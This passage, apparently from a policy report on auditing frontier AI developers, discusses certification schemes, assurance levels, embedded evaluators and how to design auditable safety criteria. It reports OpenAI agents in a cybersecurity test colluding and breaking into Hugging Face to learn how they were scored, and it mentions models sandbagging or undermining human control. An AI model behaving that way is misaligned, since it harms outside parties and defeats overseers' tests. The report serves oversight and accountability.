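| Loss of control | Monitoring and oversight that the company designs | Not covered | Tests for unauthorised actions by the agent |
| Internal use of models | Covered if the company includes it in the scope | Covered if it is part of the examined service | Covered if the company submits the internal agent |

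The overlap is greatest for theft, because companies have decades of experience in controlling access to valuable files. Even there, neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies how capable a thief the controls must stop. A developer could hold both with defences that would keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service.

AIUC's misuse tests are limited in a different way, because an agent that refuses to help with a cyberattack may run on a model that could carry one out if somebody removed the safeguards. For a developer worried about theft, the model's capability without safeguards matters more, because a thief could remove them.

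Internal use of models is the easiest risk to leave out of a certificate's scope, although Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover it. A developer might use its newest model to write code and run experiments for months before customers can buy access. If the scope of the developer's ISO 42001 certificate mentions only commercial products, the auditor has no reason to ask about that internal use.

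### A certified developer with an untested model

Suppose a developer receives an ISO 42001 certificate in January that covers all its general-purpose models. In June it releases a new model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks on them. Nobody at the company has tested for this ability. The certifier's first surveillance visit is in December, and what the auditor can do about the missing test depends on why the company didn't run it.

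The testers may have skipped a cyberattack test that the company's own procedure required, in order to meet the launch date. Several clauses would then apply. Clause 8.1 requires the company to carry out the processes it has planned, and clause 8.2 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Control A.6.2.4 in the annex covers how the company verifies and validates its systems. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits, and the internal auditors should notice the missing record. Clause 10.2 then requires the company to look for the cause and correct it. If the internal auditors miss the gap, the outside auditor may find it in December, provided she includes this model in her sample. Hospitals will have been exposed for six months by then, because the company does not need the certifier's permission to release a model.

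The case is harder if the procedure never mentioned cyberattacks, perhaps because the company's earlier models were bad at them. Clause 6.1.4 requires the company to assess the consequences of foreseeable misuse for individuals and society. An auditor who follows AI would consider cyberattacks foreseeable and could record a failure. But the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities that every developer must test for, so the result depends heavily on what the auditor knows. A former information-security auditor might question the company closely about hacking but accept one vague paragraph about biological weapons. The competence requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 should help, although an auditor who understands machine learning well may still know little about pathogens.

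The standard is weakest if the company considered the risk and accepted it. Its managers might have decided that hospitals should fix their own software, recorded the risk as acceptable and released the model untested. Under clause 6.1 the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and clause 6.1.3 requires designated managers to approve whatever risk remains. The auditor can ask to see the criteria and the approval, and she can object that the assessment was unsound, because clause 6.1.2 requires a method that produces valid results. But if the managers say they understand the danger and accept it, no clause sets a level of risk at which she must refuse the certificate.

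A SOC 2 report would not help, because its criteria do not cover what a model can do for an attacker. AIUC might discover the ability, but only if another company had submitted an agent built on the model and the agent's safeguards failed during testing.

### Are the certificates worth having?

Companies can apply for these schemes now, which is a practical advantage over anything designed specially for frontier AI. Accredited ISO 42001 auditors already exist, and accounting firms write SOC 2 reports under established professional rules. A developer that has been through these audits should have a list of its models and their test records. Without that information, an auditor of frontier risks might spend the first few weeks working out which models exist.

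Brown wants to keep the accounting profession's rules on independence, evidence and reporting, and to focus on writing better criteria. He draws on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits, including of their recommendation algorithms. The big accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they had few agreed criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to devise its own. Brown has an interest here, since his company sells audits and lobbied for the rules the EU adopted. His account still fits the hospital example, in which the auditor knows how to collect evidence but has no limit to compare it with.

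Critics are therefore right that these schemes certify processes and do not determine the level of risk. This is a serious objection when a company presents its certificate as evidence that its models are safe. It is a weaker reason to avoid certification altogether, because a frontier developer without the basic records that ISO 42001 requires would be hard to audit against any standard.

A company could also get more out of ISO 42001 by writing its safety framework into the management system. If the framework promises a cyberattack test before every release, that test becomes a planned process, and the certifier can check whether it took place. Anthropic says its certificate builds on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not say whether Schellman checked compliance with the policy. The drawback is that an auditor can find the company breaking any promise in the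 management system, so a cautious lawyer would advise including as few as possible.

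## How would an audit of a frontier developer work?

An ISO 42001 auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but does not normally test the model. Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for an audit that would do both. The auditor would use non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. In January 2026 they wrote that such audits did not yet exist, though they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of the simplest form. Later that year, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic began to let outsiders see more.

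### From the contract to the follow-up

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has improved its safety framework, in which it now promises to run a cyberattack test on each new model before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. It also claims that its newest model, with safeguards on, cannot help an ordinary criminal break into a hospital's network. The developer hires an outside auditor to check both statements.

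The auditor first agrees the scope with the company. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. When they checked the list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, it covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. The hospital audit is mainly about misuse, but its scope should still let the auditor follow a lead elsewhere, because a company can keep a narrow promise while a serious danger goes unexamined.

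The contract sets out what the auditor may see, how the auditor must protect it, and who settles disputes. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate these terms case by case and keep them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators, has published a first standard, AEF-1. Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators choose their own methods, their pay does not depend on the result, and they disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Readers should also be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

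Before testing, the auditor writes down what result would count against the company's claim about its model. She might decide that the claim fails if the model helps a tester with ordinary skills break into more than two of 20 simulated hospital networks. This practice, which scientists call pre-registration, makes it harder for her or the company to explain away a bad result.

An auditor's access determines what she can discover. With black-box access, she sends the model prompts and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before it answers. White-box access includes the weights and all internal activity. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for the material around the model, including training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

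They also include "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. The hospital audit needs one to show what a criminal could do if the safeguards were absent.

To protect its secrets, the company may make the auditor work on its premises or on a laptop that it monitors. The auditor also needs to protect her test questions, because a company that can see them could train its next model to answer them well. The contract should forbid this, and she can plant distinctive text in her test material that would later reveal whether a model had trained on it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's material hidden from the other during a test, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

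Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways an auditor can check the company's evidence. She can rerun some of the company's tests, normally those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, because repeating everything is expensive. She can review the method, for instance by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. She can also trace the company's reasoning from the test results to its decision to release the model. The Forum calls these checks "confirmation" and uses "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods.

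The hospital audit needs more than one of these approaches. Repeating the company's test could expose a scoring error, but if the test was badly chosen, the auditor will reach the same wrong conclusion as the company. Reviewing the method could reveal the bad choice but, as the Forum acknowledges, would miss errors in how the company ran the test. By attacking the simulated networks herself, the auditor can catch some of both kinds of error. To check the promise about testing before use, she needs release records, minutes of decisions and interviews with engineers.

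Ordinary technical problems can use up much of an auditor's time. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators run into low query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that the developer updates partway through an evaluation, which can invalidate earlier results.

The company sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors, supply evidence that was missed and respond to the auditor's conclusions. The record should include the company's objections, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining dispute. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as other professions do.

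The company may also fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for the hospitals, but it could give readers a better impression of the company than the auditor had when she started. The auditor should therefore report what she found and when the company fixed it.

The report gives the audit's scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, and the auditor's conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board and relevant executives receive the full report, and the public receives a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The auditor later checks whether the company has acted on the recommendations.

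### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, since an auditor could report no serious problem after three weeks of testing or after three years inside the company. Their cost estimates are rough, and the readiness dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
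|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
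| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access to the organisation, with tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try to bypass the safeguards, read the documents the company gives them and interview a few key staff. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could miss a capability that takes unusual skill to draw out. They also take most of the company's statements on trust, so they would not notice if its practice differed from its paperwork or if it had an undisclosed model.

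Level 2 relies more on direct evidence. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They compare written policy with release checklists, records of decisions and what staff in different departments say. They might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own rules for this release. In the hospital example, this is the lowest level at which the auditor could confirm that the promised test took place before release. She could still miss problems in areas she did not sample, a training run the company never disclosed, or sophisticated fraud.

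At level 3, the auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring alerts them when a model or its use changes. They also compare the computing power available to the company with what it says it used, which could let them conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Several people working together, or someone who had compromised the monitoring or the hardware, could still deceive them. Somebody other than the developer must pay for an audit at this level.

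At Level 4, auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several audit teams work separately, inspect buildings at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors might conclude from hardware records that the company is complying with limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. A company could still escape detection by using a completely new method of evasion or exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

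The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most, because the lower levels mainly catch mistakes and carelessness, while the upper levels are also meant to catch deception. The dates for the upper levels look optimistic. Brundage and colleagues themselves called level 3 at least very difficult in January 2026, and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

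At level 2, finding enough people who understand both the models and the risks, and who don't already work for a developer, could be harder than finding the money. Auditing a dozen developers would cost at least about $12 million a year in total, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Why audit the company as well as the model?

Even if the auditor is right that the hospital developer's main product is safe, her conclusion does not cover versions customised for particular customers or the company's internal models, which may have fewer safeguards and more access to its computers.

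Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan an attack on a hospital but agree to find a software flaw in one conversation and write code that exploits it in another. If engineers build the model into an agent that carries out many steps, it may do both without anyone asking for the whole attack. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model has worrying abilities. The auditor therefore has to examine the model in the systems where people use it, with their actual filters and permissions.

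A developer can also protect its public service well but guard its training computers and model weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

Under the proposal, the lead auditor would combine evidence about the models and systems, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Hardware evidence matters because a company that cannot account for a large share of its computing power may have trained a model it did not mention, or may not know what its own teams are doing. Evidence about decisions helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents. For example, a safety assessment deserves less weight if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

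A frontier developer is too large for anyone to examine completely. An auditor can still study the riskiest models and computing sites closely and state which other models and sites she left out, so that readers know how much of the company her conclusion covers.

### Which reviews have taken place?

Outside testing of models before release has been common for some years. OpenAI says it has supported such testing since GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 for abilities such as deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Reviews of a developer's own safety reasoning are newer.

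METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, carried out one of these reviews in 2025. It examined Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might secretly sabotage their users' work, and agreed that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues classify the review as one of the first level 1 audits. They report that the deepest access in such pilots up to January 2026 was testing through an API (the connection that outside software uses), the models' written reasoning, helpful-only versions of the models, limited internal documents, the company's private assurances and one staff interview. With that access, an auditor cannot say much about how the company behaves.

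When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published the weights, so anyone could download the model and train it further, and OpenAI could not take it back. Before release, the company trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and tested the results. Outside experts reviewed this method and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this was a review of method, so it could improve the tests but could not confirm that OpenAI had run them correctly.

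METR got much closer to a company's operations in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

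METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

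The findings are valuable because OpenAI could otherwise have been the only source on what its agents did. But the investigators were explaining one incident rather than judging OpenAI against stated criteria, so this was not an audit in the usual sense. The investigation also showed that giving reviewers much more access does not help much unless they have time to use it.

Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, auditors will learn less from interviews if employees think they could be fired for talking.

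### Has anyone reached level 2?

The closest known attempt at such an audit is METR's review of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR interviewed Anthropic staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

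METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This finding illustrates the value of confidential access, since a reader of the public report alone could not have discovered it.

Anthropic then removed some details from what METR published, which prevented METR from giving more precise estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the company under review still decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

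The length of the review, the interviews and the private documents all fit level 2, but the subject fits less well. METR mainly asked how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing and why, whereas a level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's safety tests, examine its safeguards and check whether it followed its own rules before a release. No auditor appears to have announced a full level 2 audit by late November 2026, so the forecast of early to mid-2026 seems to have been too optimistic, though probably not by much. Brundage and colleagues had said the forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets, and both remain unsettled.

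### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who works inside a company for a long time can notice things a visitor would miss. American regulators already place inspectors in the largest banks and in nuclear power stations, and Brundage and colleagues suggested something similar for AI. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

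Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, which raises doubts about the evaluation's independence.

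By mid-October Anthropic had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that six people cannot complete a full audit, but they could check one important claim thoroughly if they chose it themselves.

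OpenAI announced its arrangements for embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has the most clearly defined job. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened when OpenAI used the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

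METR will first look for bad behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, but it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

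In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told reporters that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

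The rules limit what Apollo Research can publish. If an engineer tells it that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, for example, it can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a safeguard because readers can at least see where evidence is missing. OpenAI can also ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

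More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had asked for much more in an open letter in September. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that they wanted several evaluation groups at each company, with full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff. Under this arrangement, companies would have to give up some secrecy and would probably move more slowly.

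As thezvi pointed out, none of OpenAI's four engagements checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. This is a large omission, since most audit proposals start there. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. The auditor in the hospital example would need the same information to learn whether a failed cyberattack test had ever delayed a launch.

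## What makes a safety criterion auditable?

The auditor in the hospital example decided that the developer's claim would fail if a tester using the model broke into more than two of 20 simulated networks. She could have set the limit at one or five, and another auditor might have measured something else. Her conclusion depends on the criterion, so she needs a way to tell good criteria from bad ones. Accountants have long experience with this problem, because companies also hire them to check claims about things other than money, such as greenhouse gas emissions or anti-bribery procedures.

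### Five tests from accounting

The main rules for this work are in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Before accepting a job, the auditor needs suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

A relevant criterion helps its intended readers make a decision. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether criminals could use the model to shut down its network. Testing whether the model can attack a realistic copy of a hospital network is a much better guide to that than its score on a multiple-choice exam about hacking.

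A complete criterion covers everything that could reasonably be expected to change the reader's decision. A criterion that covers only the public chatbot is incomplete because it omits the version that business customers can connect to hacking tools.

A criterion is reliable if different auditors get reasonably consistent results when they apply it in similar circumstances. "The company runs the cyberattack test on the exact version it releases" meets this standard, but "The company tests its models thoroughly" does not, because two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as thorough.

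A neutral criterion is free from bias. A developer whose model scores 58 has a reason to propose a limit of 60. The limit might still be right, but someone with no stake in the model's launch should be able to defend it without knowing the score.

The last test is that readers can understand the criterion. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, adds that it should not be open to significantly different interpretations. If a developer reports that its model is "below the High threshold" for hacking, this means only that the model does not meet that company's definition of "High", but a hospital manager might conclude that the model is harmless.

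These tests can conflict. When an auditor words a criterion more exactly, others can apply it more consistently, but it may leave more out. The IAASB leaves the balance to professional judgement.

To check whether a law may be too vague to audit against, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with it. If a law required "appropriate" testing for cyberattacks, a developer that spent an afternoon testing and one that spent six months could both claim to have obeyed. ICAEW's remedy is for management to write down how it has applied the law and why, so that the auditor can audit against that document as well as the law. ICAEW says that even ISO 27001 should be converted into control objectives specific to the company before an auditor can use it as a criterion for this kind of report.

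According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one. A three-week audit can therefore examine less evidence than a year-long one, but it needs equally clear criteria.

IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. Brown points out that most criteria for AI have no such backing. People develop them for a particular engagement, so each auditor has to establish that they are suitable.

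### Four kinds of criterion

The easiest question for the hospital auditor is whether the company kept its promise to run a cyberattack test before anyone used a new model. She compares the date of the test with the date of first use, and almost any two auditors would agree on the answer.

Many real promises are looser than this. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, in which the company said it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Because of the word "may", an auditor could hardly find the company in breach if it consulted no one. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues recommend "if-then" commitments, which state what will trigger an action. The hospital developer could promise that if a model scores above 50 on the cyberattack test,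 two outside experts will review its safeguards before release. An auditor can check whether the company kept that promise, although the company still decides how much to promise.

An auditor could instead check whether the company followed a prescribed process. Homewood and colleagues describe two ways to break a safety framework into parts an auditor can check, and both would also work for an outside standard. In a control framework, the auditor checks whether specific controls are in place, such as software that blocks untested releases. In a process framework, she judges how mature each process is, for instance whether testing happens the same way every time or depends on one conscientious engineer. But a company can follow an excellent process, learn from it that a model is dangerous, and release the model anyway.

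A third kind of criterion requires a measured result to stay below a threshold, such as two break-ins in 20 attempts. The hospital then learns something about the model itself, if the test measures what it is meant to. This kind of criterion is harder to check than a date, because the auditor has to repeat the test or examine closely how the company ran it. Someone also has to justify the threshold.

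The fourth criterion is whether the overall risk is acceptable, which is what the hospital and the public most want to know. To judge this, the auditor would have to estimate how many criminals will use the model, how well hospitals can defend themselves and how much harm an attack would do. She would then have to decide how much of that harm is tolerable in return for the model's benefits. Auditors have no special authority to make that decision. Legislators have a better claim to it, and the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, contains a benchmark of acceptable risk.

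The first two kinds of criterion are easy to check and hard to dispute, but a company can meet both and still sell a dangerous model. The fourth addresses the danger directly, but two careful auditors using it could reach opposite conclusions. An audit that covers only the easy criteria should not be called a safety audit. The IAASB allows an auditor to examine one part of a subject if only that part has suitable criteria, but the report may then need to state that it does not cover the whole. The hospital auditor could confirm that the release records are in order and state that she has formed no view on whether the model is safe.

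### A cyberattack claim in full

An auditor cannot check a developer's claim that its model "gives no material help with serious cyberattacks", because "material", "help" and "serious" could each mean several things. The limit of two break-ins in 20 does not show how much the model helped, because the testers might have managed some break-ins without it. To measure that, the auditor needs to compare the testers' results with and without the model.

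She could write the criterion as follows. The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has agreed on the right ones.

| Part | What the auditor writes | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards on, the model does not materially improve the chance that one person with ordinary IT skills can take control of a hospital network within a week | Which attackers, targets and versions of the model matter |
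| Test | Volunteers attack a simulated network. Half, chosen at random, use the model, and the others use search engines and existing software | Whether the volunteers and the network are realistic, and which tools the comparison group may use |
| Threshold | An improvement of 10 percentage points or more is material | How much extra danger is tolerable |
| Effort | Two specialists first spend 200 hours looking for ways around the safeguards, and the volunteers receive every method that works | How hard real criminals would try |
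| Decision rule | The claim passes only if the 95% upper bound on the improvement is below 10 points. Any retest uses new networks | Who bears the burden of proof, and how sure is sure enough |

The choice of tools for the comparison group could decide the result. If its members may use a rival's model that is already good at hacking, the new model will appear to add little. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI have defined acceptable risk partly by reference to what competitors have released. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if criminals can easily get an equivalent. But every developer could then pass by pointing to the others, while hospitals face increasingly capable attackers. The auditor should therefore also report the result against a comparison group without any advanced AI.

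The effort requirement prevents testers from getting a reassuring result by barely trying. Volunteers who give up after the model's first refusal will not learn much about what a determined criminal could do. Criminals also share methods, so most do not need the skill to find a way around the safeguards themselves. If the specialists find nothing in 200 hours, the auditor should report the 200 hours along with the result, because the specialists might have succeeded with another 200.

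The decision rule can determine whether a claim passes. Suppose 120 volunteers take part, 60 in each group, and five people break in with the model and three without it. The measured improvement is about 3 points, well below the limit. But with so few volunteers, the true effect could be larger, and the 95% upper bound is about 11 points, so the claim does not pass. With 240 volunteers and the same success rates (ten break-ins and six), the upper bound falls to about 9 points, and the claim passes.

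Under this rule, the company has to show that the improvement is small. If the auditor instead had to show that it was large, the claim would have passed both times, and the company would have a reason to prefer small, uninformative tests. However, the stricter rule is more expensive. If each volunteer costs $2,000 for the week, the larger trial costs $480,000, which is most or all of what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost.

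The 10-point limit is the hardest part to defend. An improvement of 10 points means two more successful attacks a year if 20 people would try such an attack anyway, and 200 more if 2,000 would. The trial cannot measure how many people will try, and more may do so if the attack becomes easier. A measured threshold can therefore look objective while depending on an unwritten judgement about acceptable risk.

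### What 3,000 clean tests can show

A cheaper test uses software to send the model harmful requests and counts how often the safeguards fail. Suppose the model refuses all 3,000 requests. If each request has the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance that none of n requests does is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

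(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to establish that. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 requests are 30 requests, each reworded 100 times, and all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the auditor has in effect run 30 tests. The upper bound is then almost 10%.

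The bound applies to future requests that resemble the auditor's sample, but attackers search for unusual requests that get past the safeguards. For example, a strange mixture of languages and computer code might work every time but never appear in a random sample of three million requests. Once somebody posts it online, thousands of people could use it the same day.

Even an unskilled criminal could defeat a safeguard through persistence. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The auditor should therefore use random tests to estimate how often safeguards fail in ordinary use, and give skilled testers a stated amount of time to estimate how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

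Auditors still lack agreed guidance on how many of a model's outputs make a sufficient sample, or how large an error must be to matter. As Brown observes, they developed their methods for subjects such as financial statements, which do not change each time someone reads them.

### Auditing an argument

When no single threshold is good enough, the developer can submit a safety case, as manufacturers of self-driving vehicles do under UL 4600. The hospital developer might argue that the risk is acceptably low because its safeguards stop most criminals, its monitoring catches most of the rest, and thieves cannot steal the model and run it without these protections. It would attach the results of the volunteer trial, a record of how quickly staff caught planted attackers, and a report on its computer security.

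The auditor first checks that the evidence is genuine, then whether it supports the conclusion, which is often the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that in tests the safeguards stop 90% of attacks and the monitoring catches 90% of the attacks it sees. The developer multiplies the two failure rates and concludes that 1% of attacks will succeed. This is correct only if the two protections fail independently. A criminal who convincingly poses as a hospital's security tester might fool both. If the same attacks get past both protections, as many as 10% could succeed.

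Some criteria for a safety case are easy to apply even though its conclusion requires judgement. The developer should list its assumptions, answer the best evidence against its case, and state what would make it withdraw the conclusion. The auditor also looks for what the developer left out, such as a version of the model that a customer runs without monitoring. In the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, level 2 auditors verify most or all aspects of the company's safety cases, and level 3 auditors directly verify every material aspect.

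Auditors may disagree about whether a model meets a criterion. One may find the evidence on monitoring convincing, while another thinks the planted attackers were too easy to catch. The criterion might then fail the accountants' test of reliability, and the company could hire whichever auditor was easier to persuade. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access. This would be expensive, but if two competent teams cannot agree on whether a model is safe enough, hospitals should know that before relying on either team's conclusion.

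People can agree that a system is safe and be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not checked their work properly. AI developers may reason the same way about a model that has been on sale for a year without a disaster. An auditor can guard against this by asking one team member to argue that the model is dangerous.

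### Fixed rules and general principles

Publishing a criterion can make it less useful. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once authorities relied on them for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, usually in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A benchmark is valid only while its scores track the ability it was designed to detect, and when developers optimise for the scores, they increasingly reflect that optimisation instead of the ability.

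*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to distinguish several causes, including selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. Each could undermine the hospital test.

Choosing which version of a model to release can make a test result misleading, even if the developer is honest. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, and each would enable break-ins on 15% of networks. Under the original rule, which allows break-ins on no more than two of 20 networks, each version has about a 40% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests all five and releases one that passes, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will pass. The auditor should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and count the failures too.

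In the causal case, an intervention changes the score without changing the danger. The developer might train its model to refuse any request that mentions a hospital, which would improve the result but leave water companies as exposed as before. In the adversarial case, somebody tries to defeat the test, for example by obtaining the simulated networks and training the model to fail on them.

Secrecy helps with the last two, but readers also need to know what the auditor measured. The IAASB requires that the report's intended users have access to the criteria. The auditor can satisfy both needs by publishing the claim, threshold and decision rule while keeping the test networks secret and replacing them regularly. A developer that then trains its model to resist attacks on hospital networks in general will have made the model safer, which is the purpose of the test.

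*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits in the European Union, calls for oversight by outside institutions that do not have to follow hard standards. Civil society groups could then investigate a harm that no standard mentions. Such oversight is a good way to find new problems but a poor basis for a certificate, because a company could not know in advance what it had to do to pass.

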